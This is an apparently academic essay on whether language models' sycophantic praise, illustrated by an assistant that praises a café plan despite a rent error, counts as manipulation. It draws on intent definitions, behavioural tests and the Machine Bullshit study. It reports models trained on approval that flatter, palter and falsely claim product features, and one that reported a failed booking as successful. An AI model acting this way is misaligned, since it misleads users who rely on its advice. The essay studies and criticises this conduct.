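Unearned praise can affect a café owner the way manipulation does, whether it comes from a person or a chatbot. On intention-based accounts, however, influence is manipulation only if the influencer has a certain aim or state of mind. A chatbot may therefore not be manipulative on these accounts, depending on how much of an aim manipulation requires and whether a language model can have one.

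### Aims that people don't know they have

Some philosophers think a manipulator must intend to lead the target astray. Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that this requirement is too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it is enough to try to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means, even if the manipulator isn't aware of having this aim.

The consultant whose pay depends on her ratings could meet both conditions without deciding to deceive a client. She wants five stars and says whatever tends to earn them. If she had checked the figures carefully and still missed the rent error, she would have been mistaken but not reckless.

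Kate Manne's example of Joan shows how people can hide an aim from themselves. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who, she thinks, don't give her enough attention. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend this. Part of the evidence is who receives the gifts. If Joan lost interest in buying presents for a nephew as soon as he began to ring every week, it would be hard to believe that generosity was her only motive.

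Manne goes further and suggests that people can act manipulatively even when they consciously intend not to. The consultant might likewise resolve to be blunt with her clients and still flatter one of them about his menu the next day. Philosophers who require a conscious intention can reply that Joan isn't being manipulative, but her relatives would still have a complaint against her, and "manipulative" seems the natural word for what she does.

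The aim needn't be selfish or hostile either. The essay *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly sets out to make people happy. She convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile before he died. The essay classes this as manipulation although Amélie means well. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's flattery could be manipulative even if it only makes people feel good. The essay assumes that manipulative behaviour is intentional, but adds that intentional behaviour needn't be "entirely deliberate or self-transparent".

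Young children are an even harder case for the requirement. They sometimes behave manipulatively before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories demand, often because they have no other way to get what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem about certain personality disorders, and quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who describes some patients' manipulation as "an integral part of their interpersonal style". Youth or illness may reduce the blame, but a theory looks wrong if it implies that these people can't manipulate anyone. Ordinary people also manipulate others without planning to. Klenk observes that manipulation thrives in close relationships, even among people who would never coerce anybody.

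Judging by these cases, manipulation requires very little conscious planning, but the conduct must still have a purpose. A widower's sadness may bring his children home every weekend, but he isn't manipulating them if he would be just as sad with nobody there to see it.

### Definitions of intent for machines

Computer scientists have tried to define intent precisely enough to apply it to software. Carroll and colleagues summarise two attempts. On the first, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, an agent roughly intends an action if three conditions hold:

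1. The agent performed the action.
2. It could have done something else.
3. The action was at least as good as any other in expected utility, judged by the agent's own model of the world and its own utility function (a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome).

Henry Ashton's most basic definition, inspired by criminal law, concerns results instead of actions. A system intends a result through an action if four conditions hold:

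1. Alternative actions exist.
2. The system can observe when the result occurs.
3. It foresees that the action causes the result.
4. The result is beneficial for the system.

The café assistant meets Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's conditions if it expects praise to do at least as well as criticism by its own standards. The praise is then intended, but these conditions don't identify its purpose. Ashton's definition addresses purpose, but two of its conditions are awkward to apply. The assistant would see a grateful reply, but it may never see the owner's click, which may go straight to the company. It is also unclear how a click benefits a model that has finished training. If "beneficial" just means that the model's objective ranks approval highly, applying the test requires knowing that objective first.

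*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intent by the reasons for which an agent acts. In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intended an outcome if some alternative action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been certain to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

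The full definition allows for several reasons at once, and for outcomes that depend on circumstances. Suppose an agent follows a policy π, and Y is a set of things its policy affects. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as π would have made it

The agent may intend Y only in some circumstances, and then Y is fixed only in those. Both Y and the set of circumstances must also be as small as possible. Otherwise, anyone could add Alice's car to Y alongside the insurance money, and Bob would count as having intended to destroy the car.

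This definition corrects a fault that Ward and colleagues find in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome. The older definition requires that the agent intend to influence the matter in question, and that the outcome be possible under its policy and the best one for the agent. Ward and colleagues imagine an app that recommends videos and earns most when a user falls asleep with it running, though it can't cause this. Under the older definition, the app intends its users to watch only when they are asleep, whereas under the newer one it intends them to watch only when its recommendations cause them to.

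### Would the assistant still praise the plan?

To apply this test to the café, suppose the assistant values only a thumbs-up, which is worth 1. It expects a thumbs-up 90% of the time if it praises the plan and 60% of the time if it mentions the rent, so praise is worth 0.9 and the correction 0.6. If the correction were guaranteed to earn approval whenever praise would have, it would also be worth 0.9, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer praise. By this test, it praised the plan in order to win approval. An assistant with a mere habit of praise would not meet the test, because if it in effect values praising plans, guaranteed approval for the correction gives it no reason to switch.

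An assistant that intends to win approval may also intend to mislead the owner, depending on why the owner clicks thumbs-up. If the owner clicks only because the reply has convinced them that the plan is sound, then guaranteeing that belief would also guarantee the approval, so the assistant intends the belief as a means to the click. If the owner clicks because kind words are pleasant, whether or not they believe them, the false belief is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. A philosopher who thinks manipulators must intend to lead people astray would not call the assistant manipulative in the second case, but on Baron's view it still could be. The assistant doesn't intend the owner to sign the lease in either case, because winning approval doesn't depend on that.

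Intent also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is on his way to murder his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. Similarly, an assistant that never noticed the mismatch between the two rents can't have intended to hide it, however much it wanted approval. One could test whether the assistant can find the mistake by giving it the same document and asking only whether the rent is right. A correct answer would show that it can, but not that it had found the mistake when it praised the plan.

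Nobody can read a model's utility function off its replies, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best available policy, even after changes to its environment, and follows its current policy only when that is strictly better than the alternative. The second assumption matters in the café example because an assistant whose only aim is approval is indifferent between praise and correction once approval is certain. It might go on praising the plan, and the behavioural test would then miss its intention to win approval. If it also gave accuracy a little weight, it would switch to the correction.

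Ward and colleagues illustrate the behavioural test with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During one program's training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, so collecting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. A program trained with coins in many places did go after the coin.

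Approval training may or may not give a model something like an aim. If every user in training liked praise, the model could learn simply to praise, and would keep doing so even with a user who hated it. If some users liked praise and others liked criticism, the model would get more approval by working out what each one wanted. Real users vary, and so did the simulated therapy users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, where the model learned to tell them apart. So varied feedback may be more likely than uniform feedback to produce something like an aim, even if it produces less flattery overall.

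The consultant who stopped looking for bad news years ago might go on praising her clients for months after they stopped rating her. By the behavioural test, her praise would no longer be aimed at ratings. But people who manipulate out of habit are among the cases that count against a strict intention requirement. If failing the test doesn't clear her of manipulation, it is hard to see why it should clear the assistant.

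### Whether models have aims at all

A definition based on utility and policies can apply to a very simple program, and many people would deny that such a program wants anything. Baron's and Manne's cases don't settle whether something can have an aim when it may not be conscious of anything. Joan is unaware of one of her motives, but she is a conscious person who wants and notices many other things.

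In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that this step is sometimes reasonable, starting from how people recognise other minds. Someone who had corresponded with a pen pal for a lifetime would conclude that the pen pal had a mind without ever meeting them, and it would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion just because the pen pal turned out to be a machine. The conclusion could still be wrong, and they defend it only for states that can be understood in undemanding terms, such as beliefs and desires. They urge more caution about consciousness.

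Critics can challenge this conclusion by showing that a model's abilities fail where a real mind's wouldn't. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student never learned arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of argument but think people use it too quickly. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word in chunks, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes, such as answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

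The same objection applies to the claim that a model aims to win approval. A model with that aim should pursue it fairly consistently, but models are sycophantic in some situations and not in others. Huang and Zhang found that how easily a model gave way to a user's opposing opinion was almost unrelated to how easily it gave way to a simple challenge. This looks more like separate habits than one general aim. The evidence isn't conclusive, since people who crave approval also give way on some subjects and hold firm on others, but it makes the claim less likely.

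Another challenge is that the model praises people because training rewarded praise, so there seems to be no need to suppose it also has a desire. Grzankowski and colleagues don't think arguments of this kind are decisive. One reason to doubt them is that an explanation of where a behaviour came from needn't rule out an explanation of how it works now. Evolution may have given people their drive for approval, and they still want approval. Similarly, knowing that training rewarded praise doesn't settle whether it produced a habit or an aim.

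Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that models have no real agency. He starts from moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action. Such an agent must regard its actions as its own, and its thoughts must be about things in a way that has meaning for the agent. Keshet calls this second requirement intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer lacks it, in his view, because a reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but hasn't made a mistake. He thinks a language model's words are like the thermometer's reading.

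Keshet adds that a model doesn't choose its words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word fragment, and a sampling procedure picks one. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, but this randomness doesn't make the model their author. He thinks this is also true of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several candidate answers, because the same process generates the steps and nothing recognises one answer as better supported than another.

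Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to choice, but it doesn't rule out choice either. He notes that a developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable fragment. Doing so would not change the question of whether the model has aims. His description of training covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning. That stage doesn't prove that the model has aims, but an account of what the model learned has to include it.

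His conclusion also concerns responsibility, which requires more than manipulation does. A four-year-old can manipulate her parents without being fully responsible for it. The model's lack of commitment to what it says is also weak evidence against manipulation, since flatterers don't usually believe their own compliments. Keshet's stronger objection is that nothing has meaning for the model itself. If so, it can't want the owner's approval even in the way that Joan wants her relatives to feel guilty, and it fails Baron's requirement.

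A defender of AI minds can reply that wanting something is just being in a state that plays the right role in producing behaviour, a view philosophers call functionalism. Keshet answers that playing the role doesn't by itself make a state meaningful to the system. He gives a similar answer to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires if doing so predicts its behaviour well. These replies restate the disagreement more than they resolve it, because someone who thinks that meaning consists in playing the right role will deny that the model lacks anything. Experiments on café plans wouldn't change either side's mind.

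Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, take a position between these two. They accept that some AI systems can pursue goals somewhat independently, and call these systems "agentic tools". But they treat human-like intentions as a separate question that needs its own evidence. They also warn against relying on the impression a chatbot makes. People see pursuit and conflict in cartoons of moving triangles, and users credited the simple chatbot ELIZA with understanding them. Freire and colleagues call the impression of a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

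This warning weakens the pen-pal argument. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that the illusion of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues answer that models' accuracy can decline over long conversations, and that a more consistent chatbot might create a more durable illusion. The second answer is better. A pen pal's letters were good evidence of a mind because only people could write them, but a model trained on an enormous number of such letters could write one without having a mind.

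### Looking for an aim in a trained model

We can ask whether a model behaves as though it had an aim without first settling the debate about AI minds. If it doesn't, it lacks the intention on either side's view. If it does, defenders of AI minds can call this a desire in their undemanding sense, while Keshet can call it an imitation of a desire.

Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in a few short conversations. In one, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. This suggests that GPT-4 intended its first reply to get the user medical attention. In another, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and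 stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana but continued if they had mentioned an apple.

A third conversation shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it weigh harmlessness more heavily against helpfulness.

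The same problem could easily spoil the café test. If the owner wrote "I'll give you five stars whatever you say, so be honest", the assistant might mention the rent only because the owner had asked for honesty. A fairer test would compare two messages that both mention ratings, one saying that the owner has already submitted five stars and the other that the owner will submit a rating afterwards. If the assistant mentioned the rent more often after the first message, across many plans and wordings, that would be good evidence that its praise was aimed at approval.

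The 2026 experiments on ordinary chatbots weren't designed to answer this question. Naveed and Fain's baseline model was warmer about work that users said they liked, as an approval-seeker would be. But Yao and colleagues found deference in models not yet rewarded for pleasing anyone, and OLMo 3 learned to give in to objections mostly for reasons other than people's preference for agreement. So a model can adjust its answers to suit the user without having learned to do so for approval.

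The reasoning a model writes before it answers may be more direct evidence of intention. In another version of the banana game, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first and, once the user had, that it would now guide them to "banana". This reasoning is fairly credible because GPT-4's hints followed the plan, changing once the user had said "monkey". But the researchers had given GPT-4 the goal and asked for the reasoning, so the example shows that a model can describe and follow an aim, but not that approval training creates one.

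Written reasoning is less reliable when it only explains a reply that the model might have given anyway. The therapy model in Williams and colleagues' experiment nearly always wrote that its harmful advice was good for the user, and the researchers suspected something like motivated reasoning. Keshet would go further, because he considers the reasoning just more text. Even if he is wrong, if the café assistant wrote "the owner sounds invested, so praise will earn a better rating", it might be repeating something about chatbots from its training data. The sentence would be much stronger evidence of intention if the praise disappeared when it could no longer affect the rating.

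The absence of such a sentence is weak evidence too. If Joan kept a diary, she would probably write sincerely about how fond she is of her relatives. A model's description of its praise as encouraging and kind may be no more accurate about what produces the praise. If developers train a model to write more innocent reasoning, they can't safely take the result as reassurance, because the training could change the explanation without changing the behaviour.

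Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Carroll and colleagues describe evidence that language models trained only on written records of a board game can learn to represent the state of the board, which they are never shown. In other work, programs trained to play capture-the-flag had internal activity that matched the status of the flag. Findings like these suggest that a model trained on text can represent more than the text, although Keshet could reply that the board still means nothing to a model that represents it.

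A similar study of the café assistant might find an internal pattern that matched how likely the owner was to approve. That alone wouldn't show that the assistant was aiming for approval, because tracking who is pleased with whom helps a model predict human conversation. Researchers would also have to change the pattern so that it signaled likely approval whatever the assistant wrote, and see whether the assistant then mentioned the rent.

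## Accounts of manipulation that need no intention

Some accounts of manipulation don't depend on whether a chatbot's praise is aimed at approval. That question may stay uncertain for a long time, and critics such as Keshet would deny that a model has aims whatever the experiments found. Allen Wood, for example, thinks there can be manipulation without a manipulator. If he is right, a café owner could be manipulated even if the assistant wants nothing and the company meant no harm.

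The philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson give an imaginary example in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). An Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that will interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up pairing far-right videos that call for insurrection with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, others find them repulsive but engrossing, and both groups keep watching and clicking. The engineer did not expect this, but it is still tempting to think that the algorithm has manipulated at least the second group.

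An account of manipulation that drops intention needs another way to exclude accidents. Defining manipulation as any influence that leaves people with faulty beliefs, desires or emotions would be too broad. Suppose Jane mistakes a streak of mud for a crack. The mud has caused a false belief, but it hasn't manipulated her. Or suppose Daniel is three months sober and has left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex-partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him either.

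One way to exclude these cases is to look at the victim. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) distinguishes manipulating someone from being manipulated, and proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it. On this account, Othello would have been just as manipulated if Iago had been a robot, but not if a bad dream had convinced him that Desdemona was unfaithful. The mud and the stranger do nobody an injustice, so the account excludes them. But applying it to the café requires deciding what injustice the owner has suffered, and the answer would show whether the owner was manipulated, not whether the assistant manipulates people.

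### The explanation condition

In their chapter *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Pepp and her co-authors count a feature or behaviour as manipulation if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency is part of the reason the feature or behaviour exists. The second requirement, the explanation condition, concerns the source of the influence.

The condition rules out the accidents. People mistaking the mud for a crack doesn't explain why the mud is there, and the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger has that face. The Instagram algorithm, by contrast, shows people propaganda partly because doing so keeps them watching longer than they would rationally choose to.

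Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes a simple case, the automated A/B test. Software shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and keeps whichever works better. A designer who wanted only a good page may end up with one that makes cancelling a subscription exhausting. The software kept that design because of its effect on customers, even though nobody chose it for that reason.

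In the café example, approval training meets the condition in much the same way:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the assistant praises 20% of plans like the café owner's and mentions the rent error in the rest.
2. People who read the praise tend to believe that the plan is sound, and they enjoy reading it.
3. They therefore rate praise above the correction more often than not.
4. Training makes highly rated replies more likely, so the assistant comes to praise 58% of such plans (with β = 0.5).
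5. When it praises a new owner's plan, the effect that praise had on earlier people is part of the explanation.

None of these steps involves what the assistant wants. The new owner's reaction is also irrelevant, since it happens after the reply and can't explain it. The condition requires only a partial explanation. Of every 58 plans the assistant praises, it would have praised only 20 without the ratings, so the ratings explain about two thirds of its praise.

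### Selected for pleasing or for misleading

Honest help also survives because people like it. The reward model behind Claude 2 usually scored a well-explained correction higher than a flattering answer, and an owner who hears about the rent in time may be very grateful. But a clear correction doesn't tend to bypass anyone's judgement, so surviving because people liked it isn't enough to make an answer manipulative. Praise counts as manipulation only if it survived because of the same effect that makes it manipulative.

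The second step above treats two effects of praise as one, since praise both misleads people and pleases them. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that helps separate them. The toy contains balls of several sizes, and shaking it lets the smallest ones fall through holes to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, the green balls end up at the bottom because they are small. Sober calls this selection *of* green balls and selection *for* small size. Similarly, training on ratings may select misleading praise because it pleases people, not because it misleads them.

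Telling some raters about the rent error before they compare the two replies would show how much of the rise in praise depends on raters' ignorance. In the café example, 70% of raters prefer praise. If the informed raters split evenly, training on their ratings would leave the rate of praise at 20%, so the whole rise to 58% would depend on raters not knowing about the error. If 60% of the informed raters still preferred praise, training on their ratings would raise the rate to 36%. Of the original 38-point rise, 16 points would then come from praise being pleasant and 22 from the raters' ignorance.

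Sometimes no test is necessary, as when the model that Williams and colleagues trained told users that a failed booking had gone through. That message could please them only if they believed it. Praise for a café plan is less clear-cut. Being told that the plan's finances are carefully thought through is pleasant mainly if you believe it, but a compliment on its charming concept may be pleasant even if you discount it. So a single reply can contain one sentence that training selected because it misleads people and another that it selected only because it pleases them.

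Even the second sentence might manipulate the owner's rating. The owner is supposed to be rating the advice, but pleasant words can win a thumbs-up without making the advice any better. This is about what waiters do when they smile for tips, and it is much less serious than leading someone towards a ruinous lease.

### Tactics copied from people

The assistant already praised 20% of plans before anyone rated its replies, because it had copied the habit from human writing. People flatter each other partly because flattery works. So even a model that was never rated might meet the explanation condition, because flattery worked for the people whose writing it copied.

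A tourist might read a shopkeeper a compliment from a phrasebook without knowing what it means. The compliment might be in the book because it tends to bring the price down. It would still be odd to accuse the tourist of manipulation, which suggests that using words selected because they worked for other people isn't enough to make someone manipulative.

Cuckoos suggest that manipulation doesn't require intention. A cuckoo chick's call sounds like a whole nest of hungry chicks, and it gets the foster parents to bring more food. The chick inherited the call from ancestors who got fed. It didn't invent the call or find out that it works, yet biologists readily describe this as manipulation.

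A text predictor seems closer to the tourist than to the cuckoo. Cuckoos with an unconvincing call tend to starve, so in every generation the call persists because of its effect. A model that learns to predict text copies whatever is common, including flattery that failed and flattery by characters in novels, so its praise is only loosely linked to the effect of praise on people. But the condition as stated requires only a partial explanation and doesn't limit how far back that explanation can go, so the model's praise could still meet it.

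One could count only effects that shaped the system's own training. That would include the 38 points that ratings added to the assistant's praise, but not the original 20. The drawback is that the consultant's apprentice would not count as manipulative either, because he learned to reassure clients by copying her and has never seen a rating himself.

It can be hard to tell how a real model's habit began. OLMo 3 learned to give in to objections mostly from the contrast between a large model's answers and a small one's. The habit's effect on people helps explain why OLMo 3 has it if people's approval taught the large model to give in, but not if the large model gave in for some unrelated reason.

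### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk's alternative concerns what is missing from the influence. Klenk's 2021 article on online manipulation defines it by two conditions. Someone aims to manipulate another person if and only if:

1. They aim to get the person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. They disregard whether the method reveals any reasons that the person has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

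A typical manipulator chooses a method because it works, and would have chosen it even if it revealed no reasons. This is close to Baron's idea of recklessness about the means. The description covers a wide range of conduct, including parents getting small children to behave by whatever means work. Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible, so calling conduct "manipulative" in this sense doesn't imply that it is wrong.

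These conditions seem to describe somebody with a mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats the view as requiring a certain mindset. But Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, also gives it a reading without intentions, in which the purpose of an influence can be its function. Animals, automated systems and even simple artefacts can have goals in this sense. An influence is then manipulative if its function is to affect someone and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, applies this to YouTube's "watch next" feature. Its function is to keep people watching, and nothing in it checks whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch.

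Klenk wrote in early 2024 that applications like ChatGPT couldn't yet adjust their output to any goal except predicting text, and treated models tuned for effective influence as a future possibility. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human ratings from the start. If training on these ratings favors praise because of how it affects people, winning approval is plausibly one of its functions, so the first condition may already apply to ordinary chatbots.

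For the second condition, Klenk suggests comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A system trying to help the owner judge the plan would have pointed out the rent error. The assistant left it out, which is some evidence of indifference but not proof, because an honest adviser who overlooked the error would have left it out too.

The comparison can also miss indifference. Klenk takes an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician uses good arguments only because they win votes. She gives the same speech that a sincere politician would give, but Klenk thinks she is manipulative because she cares only about what works. It follows, awkwardly, that an assistant that mentions the rent only because this owner seems to like criticism would be manipulating the owner, even though the correction is good.

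This sounds less strange if one judges the assistant by its whole policy instead of a single reply. An assistant that corrects accountants and flatters hopeful owners does both for the same reason, so the fault lies in how it chooses its replies, even when its advice to the accountants is good.

Klenk admits that his view risks counting every generative AI system as manipulative, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. One response is to redefine manipulation for machines, as Tarsney proposes in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, to hold AI to stricter standards than people. Another is to look for systems whose indifference researchers can measure.

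### Machine bullshit

Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Liars have to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, but bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. Klenk thinks manipulators are usually more like bullshitters, because they say whatever works, true or false.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this kind of indifference. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model asserts with what it appears to believe. To estimate the belief, they give the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability it assigns to a statement being true. The index is

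1 − |correlation between belief and assertion|

An index near 1 means the model's assertions have almost nothing to do with its beliefs. An honest model scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because a liar's assertions depend just as closely on its beliefs, only in reverse.

The main experiment used an imaginary shop. The shopper wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but could see only the prices, while the assistant had information about the products. The researchers compared a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B, before and after training on shoppers' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often the model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

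| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index also rose, by 0.285. The model's estimated beliefs had changed much less than its assertions, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. This also looks like a case of selection for misleading people, since telling shoppers that a television has 8K resolution satisfies them only if they believe it.

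However, the trained model was not wholly indifferent to the truth. It was still 30 percentage points more likely to claim a feature the product had than one it lacked, down from 76 points before training. A wholly indifferent model would have claimed both equally often.

The kinds of misleading answer that Liang and colleagues identified included empty rhetoric, which sounds good but contains no information, and paltering, which misleads people with statements that are literally true. Training made both more common. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect on the quality of people's choices, but paltering led to worse ones, and its estimated harm nearly doubled after training. In the café assistant's reply, calling the concept charming is close to empty rhetoric, and discussing the good menu while avoiding the rent is close to paltering.

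Models that companies train for many goals may behave quite differently from a small model trained only to satisfy shoppers. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the same kind of training increased each type of bullshit by only 8–10%, compared with 58% for paltering in the shopping scenarios. A language model classified most of the answers, and people who classified answers agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The figures for false claims about products are more reliable, because the researchers knew what information the assistant had.

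### Disregarding reasons and having no concern for them

It may be wrong to call a model indifferent, because it may be unable to pay attention to people in the first place. A driver who never checks the mirror disregards cyclists, but an empty car rolling down a hill does not, even though it is just as dangerous to them.

Klenk's functional reading removes this distinction, which makes it too broad. The function of an alarm clock's buzzer is to get someone out of bed, and its designer chose a loud noise because it works, not because it reveals a reason to get up. The buzzer seems to meet both conditions, but hardly anyone would call it manipulative. The 2021 wording avoids this result because an alarm clock can't disregard anything, but for the same reason the wording may not apply to a chatbot.

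People who study AI bullshit disagree in a similar way. According to Liang and colleagues, Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu define it by the intentions of a model's designers, because they think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the model itself, based on which outcomes the model prioritizes and how it represents reality.

On an intermediate view, a system could count as disregarding reasons if it has the relevant information and can use it in other circumstances, but the information doesn't affect its answers to people. An alarm clock has no such information, but the trained shopping model does, since it could often identify the truth in a multiple-choice question while giving the shopper a different answer. The café assistant would qualify too if it could find the rent error when someone asked about it directly. This standard explains why a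 chatbot seems more like the careless driver than the empty car, and it doesn't require the system to feel indifferent.

### Rewards for accuracy

Companies can reward accuracy as well as approval, which could in principle remove the indifference. In the café example, praise has a reward advantage of 0.85, and training raises the share of plans praised from 20% to 58%. If the company adds a bonus of 0.5 for mentioning the rent, the share rises only to 33%. With a bonus of 1, it falls to 16%. Once the bonus is large enough, the assistant mentions the rent mainly because training favoured replies that inform people, and informing people has become one of the functions of its replies.

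But a reply can be accurate without revealing reasons. If the company gives the bonus to any reply without a false statement, the assistant can earn it by praising an excellent menu and ignoring the finances. That reply would still win more approval than the correction, so training might replace false praise with paltering. To prevent this, the reward also has to cover what the assistant leaves out.

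If training has made the assistant mention errors to everyone, it differs from the politician with her good arguments. She would drop them as soon as something else won more votes, but the assistant would mention the rent error even to an owner who hates criticism. If it told only the owners who welcome criticism, it would be like the politician, revealing reasons only because doing so is rewarded.

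Rewarding accuracy makes less difference to whether the assistant meets the explanation condition. It might cut the share of plans the assistant praises from 58% to 33%, but that would still be above the original 20%, partly because of the praise's effect on people. The assistant would still manipulate some owners, though fewer than before.

### The two accounts and the café plan

The table compares the two accounts on several replies that the café owner might receive. It uses the functional reading of Klenk's view.

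| Reply | Explanation condition | Indifference view |
|---|---|---|
| Praise that ratings favoured because people believed it | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Praise that ratings favoured only because it was pleasant | Not manipulation, except perhaps of the rating | Manipulation |
| Praise copied from human text, with no ratings involved | Manipulation only if the success of human flatterers counts | Doubtful, because the praise may have no function |
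| A correction that ratings favoured because it informed people | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, unless the assistant corrects only the owners who like it |

The indifference view and the explanation condition differ most clearly on praise that is merely pleasant, where the explanation condition gives the better answer. A barista who tells every customer to have a lovely day may have learned that people like it. The remark is meant to affect them and doesn't reveal a reason for anything, so it counts as manipulation on the indifference view. Klenk can add that such manipulation is harmless, but then calling something manipulative is no longer much of a criticism.

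The indifference view gives a better account of an assistant that adjusts its honesty to its audience. Under the explanation condition, only the misleading replies are faulty, although the assistant chose the good ones in the same way. Someone deciding whether to rely on the assistant would want to know this.

The accounts agree about the café reply itself, provided that people rated the praise higher because they believed it. They also agree about the consultant who stopped looking for bad news years ago. Her praise lasted because clients took it for a real assessment, and she no longer checks whether it gives them any reason to sign a lease.

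The two accounts call for different evidence. To apply the explanation condition to a real chatbot, a researcher would need the ratings that shaped it and some idea of why people gave those ratings, and companies rarely publish either. Indifference is easier to investigate from outside the company. A researcher could send the chatbot the same café plan from hundreds of imaginary owners, some hopeful and some hard-headed, and count how many of them it tells about the rent.

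## How ordinary people and the law judge influence by machines

"Human moral standards" can mean the standards people apply in everyday life, whatever philosophers conclude about manipulation. Experiments can show whether people apply those standards to machines. Laws are a more formal public standard, and since February 2025 the European Union has banned some manipulative uses of AI.

### Lies and guilty knowledge

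The philosopher Markus Kneer tested whether people think a robot can lie (*Can a Robot Lie?*, 2021). He gave 333 people in the United States a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken was an experienced employee in half of the versions and a robot that could make its own decisions in the others. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says that she isn't in the hotel. In some versions he is right by accident, because the manager has just gone out.

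When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In every version, roughly three quarters or more thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest. Participants blamed the robot as much as the human.

So people seem willing to judge at least one kind of dishonest influence by the same standard. But the story told them what Ken thought and knew, and we don't know that about the café assistant. When the statement was false, about ten percentage points more people said that Ken had lied than said that he intended to deceive. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that some people may have seen an "indifferent lie", told without caring whether the guest believed it. That would be close to Klenk's idea of manipulation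 as indifference.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) studied how people judge knowingly taking a risk, rather than lying. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who managed a farm's potato fields and used a new fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. In different versions of the story, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season made many local people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

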